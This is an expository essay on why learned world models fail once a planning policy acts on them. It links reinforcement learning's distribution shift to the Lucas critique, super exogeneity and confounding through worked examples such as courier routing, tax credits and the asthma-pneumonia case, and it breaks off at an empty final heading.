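# Why learned world models break once the planning policy acts on them

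## How an agent fits a world model and plans with it

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned predictor of what will happen next, given the current situation and an action. An agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or software that books flights, can use one to compare actions by their predicted results before acting. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict the controller's future inputs from its past inputs and actions. The idea spread through deep learning after 2018, when David Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents entirely inside simulations generated by a neural network.

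Researchers who build planning agents usually use "world model" to mean a learned function that predicts the next state, often with a second one that predicts the reward. People now also use the term more broadly, for video generators, language models and much else. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, remarks that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing a model of the world.

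A learned world model is fitted to a record of past behavior, but it is usually used to find a different and better way of acting.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn to act from rewards. Its standard setting is the Markov decision process. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes a version in which the agent observes a state sₜ at each time step t and picks an action aₜ. The environment then returns a reward rₜ and moves to a new state sₜ₊₁.

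Suppose a courier company wants software to route its vans. The state is a van's position, the time of day and the parcels still on board. An action is the next road to take, and the reward is minus the number of minutes that road takes. The transition model p(s'|s,a) gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. The state is assumed to be Markov, meaning that it holds everything about the past that bears on the future. This assumption is hard to meet because a van's log seldom records everything its driver knew.

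A policy, written π(a|s), is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The drivers' old habits are one policy and the new routing software is another.

An agent usually plans to maximize a sum of rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, because considering only the next reward would lead to bad plans. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), which researchers use as a rule of thumb for how far ahead the agent looks, called its effective horizon. This horizon is ten steps at γ = 0.9 and about 100 at γ = 0.99, the example that *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.37, and the weight drops below 0.01 only after about 460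 steps. A plan's score can therefore depend on a hundred or more predictions in a row.

One more definition does most of the work later on. The visit distribution of a policy says how often that policy reaches each pair of state and action. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) defines it as

d^π(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a | π)

The discounted occupancy d^π(s, a) is the probability that the agent is in state s and chooses action a at each time step, discounted and summed over all steps, then multiplied by (1−γ) so that the total over all pairs is one. The expected discounted return of a policy is its average reward under d^π, divided by (1−γ). A change of policy can therefore raise the return only by changing where the agent goes and what it does there. d^π can change completely even when the environment's dynamics stay the same.

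### Fitting, planning and acting

*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) describes a template that many methods share, in which the agent fits a model to past data, then plans or learns with what the model generates.

A behaviour policy first acts in the environment and produces a dataset of triples (s, a, s'), each recording a state, the action taken, and the next state. The behaviour policy might be a team of human drivers, an earlier version of the agent, or a program that picks actions at random. Often it is a mixture, because engineers pool logs from several operators.

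Next, the engineers fit the model by choosing parameters θ that give high probability to the transitions in the dataset, which means maximising the sum of log p_θ(s'|s,a) over all the triples. If the model outputs a single guess instead of probabilities, they minimise the squared distance between the guess and the true s'. Either way, the model receives a real state and a real action, and is scored only on how well it predicts the next state. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the reward plays no part in this step. If two roads appear equally often in the logs, a mistake about one that matters to every delivery counts as much in training as a mistake about one that is a dead end.

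The agent then plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted sum of rewards, using p_θ in place of the true p. The result is the planning policy. Control engineers call this approach certainty equivalence, which means acting as though the estimate were the truth.

Finally, the planning policy acts in the real world. Many systems then add the outcome to the dataset, refit the model and repeat the process, while others go through it only once.

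Fitting a world model looks almost the same as system identification, an older practice in control engineering. But Lambert and colleagues point out that engineers doing system identification choose test inputs to cover the whole range of states and actions, and assume they can collect as much data as they like. A learning agent tries to use little data and collects most of it while pursuing a goal, so large regions of states and actions are barely sampled. The resulting model is local. It is accurate near the paths in the data, but nothing in its form shows where it stops being accurate.

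### Three ways to use the model

Some agents search each time they make a decision. From the current state, the planner proposes many action sequences and uses the model to predict where each would lead. Each prediction after the first takes the model's previous output as input, and this chain of predictions is called a rollout. Oh reserves the word "trajectory" for a sequence that really happened. The planner picks the sequence with the best predicted total reward, executes only its first action, observes the real result, and searches again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Lambert and colleagues used a version with the cross-entropy method, which samples a batch of action sequences, keeps the best few, and draws the next batch from around them. MuZero, a DeepMind system for board games and Atari, searches a tree of possible moves instead. The planning policy in such a system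 is whatever the search returns. Fresh observations help because each new search starts from the agent's real state, but the planner still relies on a chain of predictions to evaluate every candidate plan.

A second group of agents learns from experience that the model generates. The classic example is Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, from the start of the 1990s. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* describes how Dyna applies the same learning rule to real and hypothetical experience. In a real step, the agent acts in the world and updates its policy, its estimates of how good each state is, and its model. In a hypothetical step, the model supplies the next state and reward, and the agent updates only its policy and its estimates.

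Sutton tried this on a maze of 6 by 9 squares with a reward at the exit. He gave the agent 0, 10 or 100 hypothetical steps for every real one. With 100, it generally found and followed the shortest path by its fourth trip. With none, it improved far more slowly, because on early trips it learned only one more step of the route each time it reached the exit.

A table can store every transition in a maze like this correctly once the agent has tried it, because the maze is small and each move has one fixed result. Even so, the abstract of Sutton's 1991 overview, *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, refers to the "ofttimes incorrect world models" that learning produces. Sutton demonstrated the problem in an experiment where he opened a shortcut in the maze after 3,000 steps without disturbing the longer path. Two of his three agents never found the shortcut.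 Their policies kept to the old path, so their models received no data about the shortcut, and planning with those models gave the agents no reason to look for it. The third agent, which earned a bonus for trying actions it had long neglected, did find it.

The Dreamer agents do the same kind of practice with neural networks. The first, from *Dream to Control* (2019), has a model that works on a compressed summary of the camera image, so long rollouts take little compute. Each imagined rollout begins at a state from the agent's past experience and then follows the learned transition model, the learned reward model and the current policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected imagined reward. The second version, from *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), holds the world model fixed while the policy trains, and simulates 2,500 rollouts in parallel on a single graphics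 processor. Every rollout starts at a state the agent has experienced, but its later states depend on a policy that keeps changing, and real observations cannot correct the model while it is fixed.

The third use needs no purpose-built model. A developer describes a situation to a language model, proposes an action, and asks what would follow. Zhu explains that this works as well as it does because text is full of events, actions and consequences. When someone writes out an interaction as a sequence of observations and actions, a model trained to predict the next word acts as a policy when it predicts the next action and as a world model when it predicts the next observation. Several web-browsing systems, including WebDreamer, use a separate model in this way to predict what an action will lead to. Zhu also warns that standard pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar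 interventions or over long interactions. The behaviour policy here, which nobody has a record of, is the combined behaviour of everyone whose actions the training text describes.

### Where the model has to be right

All three uses have the same weak point, and it fits in one line. Write β for the behaviour policy, π for the planning policy, and ε(s,a) for the model's average one-step error at a given state and action. Then

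error in training = Σ d^β(s,a) ε(s,a)  while  error in use = Σ d^π(s,a) ε(s,a)

Both sums run over all state-action pairs with the same ε and differ only in their weights. A dataset usually counts early and late steps equally, so its weights match the discounted d^β only roughly, but the argument still holds. Fitting reduces the sum on the left, while the error the planning policy encounters is given by the sum on the right.

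A model's average error can be much larger on the steps the planner chooses than on the training data. Suppose a narrow lane accounts for one in every thousand steps in the courier's logs, and the model's travel times are off by 20 minutes there and by half a minute everywhere else. The average training error is 0.52 minutes, which looks excellent. If the planner then sends the vans down the lane for half of their steps, the average error rises to 10.25 minutes, even though the model's predictions haven't changed.

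Lambert and colleagues looked for this effect in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged "half cheetah" run. They trained 1,000 models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, and compared each model's predictive accuracy with the reward a planner earned with it. More accurate models tended to yield higher rewards when accuracy was measured on an expert controller's paths, but this relationship did not hold when it was measured on data from across the whole state space. This roughly fits the formula, since a good planner spends its time near the expert's paths and errors elsewhere reduce its reward only slightly.

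In a second, more worrying experiment, they adjusted only the last layer of one pole-balancing model, about 1% of its parameters, searching for changes that would lower the reward without hurting predictive accuracy. The reward fell from 176 to 98 while the accuracy score rose slightly. Because they searched for this model deliberately, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one like it. It does show that a model with low average error can still lead to a bad plan, even when the average covers data from the relevant region.

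The mismatch can also be harmless. Eysenbach and colleagues observe that an agent with an inaccurate model may happen to act in ways that never expose the errors. A model's accuracy therefore depends on the policy it is used with, but the planning policy does not exist until the agent has used the model to find it.

So the question is when a model fitted under one policy still predicts well under a policy chosen with its help. Economists faced it when governments used fitted models to choose new policies, and their best-known warning, the Lucas critique, is that people adapt their decisions to the new rule. For the courier company there are four ways to go wrong:

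- Hidden causes: drivers took the lane only when they had heard that it was clear, and the logs do not record what they had heard.
- Error outside the data: the new routes include roads and hours that no driver ever tried, where the model can only extrapolate.
- Optimisation that selects error: a search over thousands of routes favours those whose travel times the model underestimates, which researchers call model exploitation.
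- Other agents who respond: once the vans fill the lane every morning, other motorists and the shopkeepers along it change what they do.

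## The Lucas critique and the difference between structural and reduced-form models

By the early 1970s, economists who advised governments were using something close to a learned world model. They fitted large systems of equations to past data on income, prices and investment, fed in a proposed tax or monetary policy, and simulated the results. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that such simulations "can, in principle, provide no useful information" about what a new policy would do, although he thought the same models were very good at short-term forecasting.

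### The standard method and the objection to it

The method Lucas attacked treats the economy as

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where yₜ is the state of the economy in period t, xₜ holds the variables that come from outside the system, including those the government sets, and εₜ is a random shock. Economists choose the form of F in advance and estimate the parameters θ from past data. To evaluate a policy, they write down future values of x, hold θ fixed and run the equation forward. In the vocabulary of world models, y is the state, x the action, F the transition model and the simulation a rollout.

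Lucas's objection is about θ. The equations inside F describe what households and firms do, such as how much of their income people spend, or how many machines firms buy at a given tax rate. These choices depend on what people expect, and their expectations depend on how the government usually behaves. So θ contains decision rules that people worked out under the old policy. Lucas proposed a pair of equations instead:

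xₜ = G(yₜ, λ, ηₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ(λ), εₜ)

Here λ describes the government's policy rule and ηₜ is the unsystematic part of policy. A new λ changes both x and θ, but the standard simulation includes only the change in x. To evaluate policies properly, economists would have to estimate θ(λ), which describes how behavior varies with the rule.

Lucas set estimation error aside and compared the economy's true structure before a policy change with its true structure afterward. Even a perfect model of the old economy would mispredict the new one, and collecting more data under the old policy would not help. This differs from the problem of an agent that enters regions where its model is poor. There the true dynamics stay the same, so a model that was accurate everywhere would be safe.

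### Why good forecasts were no defense

If the parameters θ are fixed, accurate forecasts are good evidence that the models have captured something real. As the random shocks get smaller, the errors in next quarter's forecast and in a long policy simulation shrink together.

But Lucas noticed that forecasters did not act as though θ were fixed. They mostly ignored the annual data from 1929 to 1946, even though extra observations, especially extreme ones, should sharpen estimates of a fixed θ. They also kept refitting their equations, and when an equation had missed in the same direction for several quarters, they shifted its intercept to compensate. According to Lucas, this habit is why the actual forecasts from the Wharton model, one of the large American models, were more accurate than forecasts made with its published equations.

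Lucas described the practice with a model by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which the parameters follow a random walk, so each period's θ is the last period's θ plus a random step. Suppose one parameter takes steps with a standard deviation of 0.1 per quarter. A forecaster who refits every quarter never falls far behind. But nobody can refit a simulation to quarters that haven't happened yet, so the drift accumulates. Its standard deviation is 1.0 after 100 quarters and keeps growing. A model can therefore have small forecast errors even though its errors in a long simulation grow without limit.

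Lucas believed that some of this drift was systematic, because people were adapting to changes in the series they were trying to predict. He also argued that θ could change too quickly for even simulations of the next few quarters to be reliable. For example, an explicitly temporary income tax surcharge raises the share of after-tax income that people spend, because they know their income will recover.

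### Consumption and the investment tax credit

The simplest of Lucas's three examples concerns consumption. In Milton Friedman's theory, people spend a fixed share k of their "permanent" income, roughly the steady income they expect over the long run. If income has fluctuated in a certain way, their best estimate of permanent income is a weighted average of past incomes, with recent years counting most. An economist who regresses spending on past incomes will then get a good, stable fit.

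Now the government announces a permanent supplement to everyone's income. People know it is permanent, so they immediately raise their spending by k times the supplement. In the fitted equation, however, the supplement counts like any other rise in income, so predicted spending climbs only as years of higher income accumulate. With a discount factor of 0.95 and weights that fall by 30% for each year further back, the equation predicts about a third of the true effect in the first year and 84% in the fifth.

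The error fades in that case, but it doesn't always. Lucas's second example is the investment tax credit, which lets firms deduct part of the price of new equipment from their taxes. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such tax changes in work that Lucas considered the best of its kind. Their method implicitly assumed that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight recessions wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy equipment before it ends.

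Lucas's figures are a machine price of 100, an interest rate r of 14% and a depreciation rate δ of 15%. Without a credit, using the machine for a year costs 14 in interest and 15 in wear, or 29 in total. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price to 90 now and in the future, so the yearly cost falls to 26.1.

Suppose instead that firms know the credit will be gone next year. A firm that buys a machine now pays 90, and a year later it owns 85% of a machine that sells for 100 again. Its cost for the year is 90 × 1.14 − 85 = 17.6. In a year without the credit, a firm that expects it to return next year pays 100 for a machine that will lose value when the credit comes back, so its cost is 100 × 1.14 − 0.85 × 90 = 37.5.

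| What firms believe about a 10% credit | Yearly cost without it | Yearly cost with it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never offered, but permanent once offered | 29.0 | 26.1 | 2.9 |
| Off for about five years at a time, then on for one | 30.7 | 17.6 | 13.1 |
| On and off in alternate years | 37.5 | 17.6 | 19.9 |

In Lucas's model, the amount of capital that firms want rises in proportion to the fall in this cost. (The table leaves out the tax on profits, which would scale all three falls equally.) Let q be the probability that a credit arrives next year if there is none now, and p the probability that an existing credit continues. The effect of switching the credit on is then proportional to

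1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)

For the permanent credit, q is near 0 and p is near 1, which leaves r + δ. For the frequent but transitory credit, q is near 1 and p is near 0, which gives 2 + r − δ. The ratio (2 + r − δ)/(r + δ) is about 7. In the middle row, the case Lucas found more realistic, the ratio is about 4.5. The same credit, offered to the same firms, can therefore have several times the effect that the fitted model predicts.

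Lucas cautioned that these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected slower adjustment to reduce the ratio somewhat. The figures also compare years with and without a credit under an established scheme. Introducing the scheme for the first time would have a different effect, because under an established scheme the prospect of a future credit already discourages investment in years without one. For the actual American credit of 1962, nobody could say which rule firms expected the government to follow, because the policy was new.

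### Why the Phillips curve offered no usable trade-off

The Phillips curve is the tendency for unemployment to be low, and output high, when inflation is high. The major models of the time implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas's third example is a small model economy in which the data show a Phillips curve, but permanently higher inflation doesn't keep unemployment lower.

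Sellers in many separate markets each see the price of their own good but can't see the general price level. When a seller's price comes in higher than expected, demand for that good may have risen, which is a reason to produce more. Or all prices may have risen, which is no reason at all. Sellers have to guess from experience. If relative prices vary across markets with variance τ², and the general price level varies around its expected value with variance σ², the best guess attributes a share

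h = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

of the surprise to the seller's own market. Averaged over all markets, this gives

output = normal output + hβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

where β is how strongly sellers respond to a price advantage they believe in, and output is in logarithms.

Suppose average inflation stays at 2% for years and hβ is 0.5. An economist who regresses output on inflation will find a stable line with a slope of 0.5, and may tell the government that raising inflation to 6% will lift output by 2%. But once sellers expect 6%, the term in brackets averages zero and output returns to normal.

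The slope can also change. An erratic policy raises σ², so sellers attribute more of every surprise to general inflation. If σ² starts equal to τ², h is one half. If σ² then triples, h falls to one quarter, and surprise inflation raises output only half as much as before.

Economists had tried to check whether the trade-off was permanent by adding past inflation to the equation and summing the coefficients. Lucas showed that this test can wrongly indicate a permanent trade-off. If a fraction ρ of each period's inflation carries over into the next, people take that into account in their forecasts, and the coefficients sum to hβ(1 − ρ). This sum is positive whenever ρ is below one, even though the true long-run effect is zero.

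### Structural relative to which changes?

Lucas wrote that little in his essay was new. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea to Ragnar Frisch's 1938 comments on Jan Tinbergen's models of the business cycle. Frisch called a relation autonomous if it would survive changes elsewhere in the system. He thought autonomy was a matter of degree, and that the most autonomous relations were the hardest to observe.

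In 1953, Jacob Marschak asked what a decision maker needs to know. One of his cases was a monopolist who pays a tax on each unit sold. As long as the tax stays the same, the firm can choose its best output from a table of past outputs and after-tax profits, without a theory of demand. If the tax changes, the table is out of date, and the firm has to know how the tax affects its profits. In 1962, Leonid Hurwicz turned this kind of reasoning into a definition, calling a relation structural with respect to a class of changes if it stays the same under all of them.

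In Lucas's notation, let λ₀ be the policy rule that produced the data and Λ the set of rules under consideration. The model is structural relative to Λ if

θ(λ) = θ(λ₀) for every λ in Λ

A reduced-form model is a fitted relation with no such assurance, and it may hold only under λ₀. Econometrics textbooks use the term more narrowly, for equations that express each outcome only in terms of variables from outside the system. Heckman (1999) points out in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* that these equations can also describe causal effects.

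So it makes little sense to call a model structural without saying which changes it should hold under. Hall and Jorgenson's equation is structural relative to tax changes that firms believe are permanent, but it fails for temporary ones. In the Phillips curve, different parameters hold under different changes. Lucas expected β to stay the same when demand policy changes, because it reflects tastes and technology. The share h stays the same only if price volatility does, and the intercept only if average inflation does. The courier company's table of travel times is structural relative to swapping two vans' routes, but probably not relative to sending the whole fleet down one lane.

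Much of the later disagreement is about the size of the safe set Λ. Marschak thought that very few policy changes would alter the structure, and that when one did, economists could work out the new structure from new data. Lucas thought that any policy change would systematically alter the structure.

### Super exogeneity, a testable version

Robert Engle, David Hendry and Jean-François Richard, in *Exogeneity* (1983), supplied a condition that economists can check against data. It starts by splitting the joint distribution of the outcome y and the policy variable x into two factors:

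p(y, x | past) = p(y | x, past; φ₁) × p(x | past; φ₂)

In world-model terms, the first factor is the transition model and the second is the behaviour policy. The policy variable x is weakly exogenous if the quantities of interest depend only on φ₁ and no restriction links φ₁ to φ₂. The economist can then fit the first factor without modelling the policy. Strong exogeneity also requires that past outcomes do not help to predict x, which matters for forecasts over several periods. Super exogeneity requires weak exogeneity and also that φ₁ stay the same when φ₂ changes, for the class of policy changes in question.

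This last condition negates Lucas's claim, since it means that θ(λ) is constant over that class. An equation can meet the weak condition, which is all that fitting requires, and still shift as soon as the policy changes. Ericsson, Hendry and Mizon (1998), in *Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, discuss what all three conditions imply for policy analysis and illustrate them with a small model of money demand in the United Kingdom.

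An economist can test for super exogeneity by finding a period in which the policy rule clearly changed and checking whether the outcome equation stayed constant through it. In a later version by Engle and Hendry, the economist first models the policy variable, then adds measures of its changing mean and variance to the outcome equation. If super exogeneity holds, the added terms should have no explanatory power. The builder of a planning agent could run a similar test by fitting separate transition models to logs from two behaviour policies and comparing the models on the states and actions that appear in both logs.

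If a fitted equation passes a test of stability under policy change, the result covers only the kinds of change that occurred, and it means little if the change was small. Carlo Favero and Hendry concluded in 1992 that such tests are unlikely to detect the effect Lucas described unless average levels shift. A failed test is ambiguous too, because hidden causes of past actions can also make the equation shift when the policy does.

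### How much the critique matters in practice

Most of Lucas's opponents quickly accepted his logic but disputed its importance. American inflation reached 12% at the end of 1974, unemployment reached 9% in 1975, and the old Phillips curve vanished from the data. Goutsmedt and colleagues collect replies from Keynesian model builders who blamed other causes, although these events seemed to have settled the matter in Lucas's favor. Lawrence Klein reported that the Wharton model produced the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment after a conventional fiscal shock, but that both rose after a jump in food or fuel prices. Otto Eckstein ran similar exercises with another large model, ranked the energy crisis as the main cause, and put changes in policy regime among the minor sources of forecasting error.

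This is decent evidence that the models failed in the 1970s partly because they lacked an energy sector, but weaker evidence that they could predict the effects of a new policy. Klein's group added the energy and farm sectors by the middle of the decade, after the shocks had arrived. A model that reproduces an oil shock may still be wrong about the effects of changing the inflation rule.

Alan Blinder's reply is more relevant because he looked for the shift that Lucas's argument predicts. He found no change in the coefficients linking inflation to past inflation, and he reported that the Phillips curve fitted well again once economists added oil prices. Stanley Fischer complained that Lucas's followers had asserted the critique's empirical importance without demonstrating it.

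In 1995, Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the articles that cited Lucas for evidence that the critique mattered in practice and found almost none. In 2001, Jesper Lindé responded by simulating data from a model economy in which people do adapt to changes in policy, so the critique was true by construction. He then ran the super exogeneity test on samples about as short as the real ones, and the test usually missed the effect. This result depends on his model economy, but it makes the earlier findings, and probably Blinder's as well, much weaker evidence against the critique.

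To address the critique, Lucas's followers built models from "deep" parameters, such as preferences and technology, and assumed rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts match the true probabilities. Franco Modigliani accepted that policy can change the structure of the economy but found rational expectations unrealistic. Klein wanted to survey people about their expectations and model the answers.

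In work published in 2003, Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer tested whether the new models had the stability that the old ones were supposed to lack. They found that some forward-looking models with optimizing households and firms were *less* stable across changes in American monetary policy than simple backward-looking equations that fitted the data better. Heckman had already called the record of structural estimation mixed at best, since economic data had yielded few stable structural parameters. Deriving a model from theory evidently doesn't make it structural, because its parameters will still drift if the theory of how people form expectations is wrong.

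Christopher Sims, by contrast, called the assumptions behind the large models "incredible" and preferred vector autoregressions, which use very little theory and predict each variable from recent values of all the variables. These are reduced-form models, so Lucas's argument should apply to them in full. In 1982 Sims defended them by arguing that real changes of policy rule are rare. Most policy decisions, he said, are moves that people already regard as possible under the existing rule, and the old statistical relations remain usable for those decisions.

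Eric Leeper and Tao Zha developed this into the idea of a modest intervention. If a policy action is small compared with ordinary past surprises, people have little reason to conclude that the policy rule has changed, and the economist may be able to ignore shifts in expectations. This gives reduced-form models a legitimate but narrow use, which doesn't help a government that wants to do something quite new.

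McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, show that reduced-form evidence can sometimes predict the effects of a new policy rule. They assume that the economy is approximately linear and that the rule affects people's behavior only through the path they expect the policy variable to take. An economist can then imitate the new rule by combining the measured effects of past policy surprises, as long as those surprises included news about future policy.

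In Lucas's tax credit example, this year's cost of using a machine depends only on today's credit and the credit firms expect next year. Suppose an economist has measured the effects of two surprises. A 10% credit for this year alone lowers the cost by 11.4, and the announcement of a 10% credit for next year raises it by 8.5. Adding the two effects gives a fall of 2.9, which is the correct figure for a permanent 10% credit, even if no government has ever offered one.

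An older method by Sims and Zha uses one kind of surprise and repeats it every period. Here, firms would get a surprise one-year credit every year. The predicted fall would be 11.4 each time, almost four times too large, because the method treats each credit as unexpected even though it comes every year.

McKay and Wolf would need a separate measured surprise for every future period to match any possible rule exactly. Economists have only a few, so McKay and Wolf use the combination that comes closest to the desired rule. They used two well-known series of monetary policy shocks, one short-lived and one more gradual, to predict how the economy would respond to a setback in investment under five alternative policies. They could closely match every policy except holding the interest rate constant.

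Their assumptions exclude economies in which people know less than the policymaker and have to infer what is happening from prices or policy itself, and the method is poorly suited to changes in the inflation target. Both limitations apply to Lucas's Phillips curve example, in which sellers infer the state of demand from prices whose volatility depends on policy, and the government wants to raise average inflation permanently.

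## Hidden causes of past actions make the fitted model depend on the policy

Lucas's argument depends on households and firms changing their behavior when the government changes its rule. An icy road is equally slippery whichever software planned the route, so an engineer may well ask why the argument should apply to a van or a robot arm.

### Why the policy drops out when the state is complete

If the log records the complete state, the warning doesn't apply. Suppose a behaviour policy β has produced a very long log. The share of steps that begin in state s with action a is d^β(s,a), and the share that also end in state s' is d^β(s,a) p(s'|s,a). A well-fitted model learns the second share divided by the first:

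d^β(s,a) p(s'|s,a) / d^β(s,a) = p(s'|s,a)

A timid driver and a reckless one would leave very different logs, but both logs would give the same estimate of what happens next for any action that both drivers sometimes took in the same state. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, use a related fact in a proof: changing the policy changes only the action probabilities in the probability of a trajectory. So the true transition model stays the same under every change of policy, as long as nobody in the environment reacts to the planner, as other motorists might.

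This is a good reply to the economic analogy, and it holds exactly in a fixed maze like Sutton's, where the agent's square is the whole state. It can fail for a log of human driving, because drivers act on things they see that the log doesn't record.

### A log that omits the ice

Write o for the part of the state that the log records and u for a part that the driver saw but the log omits. A model fitted to the log learns

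p(s'|o,a) = Σ_u p(s'|o,a,u) P(u|o,a)

The first factor describes the road and is the same under every policy. The second is the probability of each hidden condition given that the driver chose a. By Bayes' rule,

P(u|o,a) = β(a|o,u) P(u|o) / Σ_v β(a|o,v) P(v|o)

where v runs over all the hidden conditions. The behaviour policy β is now inside the fitted model. Statisticians call u a confounder, meaning a hidden cause of both the action and the outcome. A planner that can't see u has to choose its action without regard to it, so on the planner's own trips P(u|o,a) is simply P(u|o). (In a task with many steps even P(u|o) can depend on the policy, because earlier actions affect which hidden conditions the agent runs into.)

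Suppose the roads are dry or icy with equal probability, and the courier company's log doesn't record which. The old driver takes the fast route with probability 0.9 when the roads are dry and 0.1 when they are icy. On the fast route, 95% of parcels arrive on time when the roads are dry and 30% when they are icy. On the slow route, 80% arrive on time in either condition.

The roads were dry on 90% of the logged fast-route trips, so those trips succeeded 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30% = 88.5% of the time. A planner that compares this with the slow route's 80% will always take the fast route. It then meets ice on half its trips and succeeds 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 30% = 62.5% of the time. The old driver succeeded 84.25% of the time, and a planner that always took the slow route would have succeeded 80% of the time.

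Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. Increasing the number of logged trips on the fast route from 1,000 to a million reduces the standard error from about one percentage point to almost zero, but the estimate still converges to 88.5%. A test on held-out trips would confirm the wrong figure, because the same driver drove them. A measure of the model's uncertainty wouldn't reveal the problem either, because half of all the logged trips took the fast route.

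A better analysis of the same log can't determine which route is better either. The log contains no evidence about how the fast route would have done on the half of the trips where the driver avoided it. Always taking the fast route could therefore succeed anywhere from 44.25% of the time, if it would have failed on all of those trips, to 94.25%, if it would have succeeded on all of them. The slow route's 80% lies within that range, so the choice depends on evidence or assumptions from outside the log.

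The size of the error depends on how good the old driver was:

| Old driver takes the fast route when dry / icy | Old driver's success | Fast route's success in the log | Planner's choice | Planner's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 71.25% | 62.5% | slow | 80% |
| 70% / 30% | 77.75% | 75.5% | slow | 80% |
| 90% / 10% | 84.25% | 88.5% | fast | 62.5% |
| 100% / 0% | 87.5% | 95% | fast | 62.5% |

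The log from the driver who ignored the ice gives an accurate estimate. The estimate from the second-row driver's log is 13 points too optimistic, but this does no harm here because 75.5% is still below 80%. The best drivers' logs are the most misleading, which is a problem for engineers who build planners from demonstrations, because they usually seek out skilled operators.

### Asthma and pneumonia

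A similar error nearly affected patients in the mid-1990s, when a large American project tested machine learning methods for predicting the probability of death from pneumonia. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that one method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

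Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than the general population, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked well. Without hospital care, their risk is much higher. A hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to admit would have sent home some of the people who most needed care.

The hidden variable differs a little from the ice. The data did record asthma, along with 45 other facts from the patient's history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray, but these facts did not include the care that the patient then received. So the model averaged over the hospitals' own decisions:

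p(death | patient) = Σ_a p(death | patient, a) β(a | patient)

Adding the treatment a to the data would have removed this sum and brought back the ice problem, because doctors choose treatments partly based on signs of illness they never record.

Testing on held-out patients could not reveal the problem, because they had received the same kind of care as the rest and the asthma rule was correct for them too. In one of the project's datasets, the researchers held back 4,352 of the 14,199 patients as a test set. Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but the researchers decided against using them on patients. If the rule-based method had learned the asthma pattern, the networks surely had as well, and nobody could tell what else they had learned. The project used logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could find the weight responsible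 and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana's team fitted a newer kind of readable model to the same data and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and the team suspected the same cause. Such a repair works only where an expert already knows the model must be wrong. Most people know asthma is bad for the lungs, but a hidden cause in a less familiar subject could go unnoticed.

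In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana adds that the unrepaired model is good for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die under the care they now get, and does not plan to change that care.

### Prices, sales and endogeneity

Economists call this problem endogeneity, meaning that an explanatory variable, here the action, is correlated with unobserved causes of the outcome. They met it early, when they tried to estimate how much less people buy when a price rises. As Angrist and Krueger (2001) explain in *Instrumental Variables and the Search for Identification*, supply and demand both shift over time, so each observed pair of price and quantity is a point where the supply and demand curves crossed at that time.

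Here is a small version. Let buyers want 100 − p + u tonnes of flaxseed at price p, where u is a shift in demand that nobody records. Let farmers supply p + w tonnes, where w depends on the growing weather. The market clears at

p = (100 + u − w)/2  and  quantity = (100 + u + w)/2

If u and w are uncorrelated, a regression of quantity on price finds a slope of

(Var u − Var w) / (Var u + Var w)

The true slope of demand is −1, but the fitted slope is positive if demand varies more than supply. It is +0.5 when the variance of u is three times that of w. An economist relying on this slope might tell the government that fixing the price 10 higher by law will lead buyers to take 5 more tonnes, when they will actually take 10 fewer. High prices went with high sales in the data because strong demand caused both, just as dry roads led to both good deliveries and the choice of the fast route.

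A merchant who only observes the price can still use the regression to guess the volume of trade, but its predictions are wrong for someone who sets the price. The Lucas critique also describes fitted relations that break under a new policy, but it attributes the break to people changing how they behave in response to the policy. Endogeneity doesn't require such a change, and in this market the buyers' demand curve is the same before and after the law.

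### What each remedy assumes

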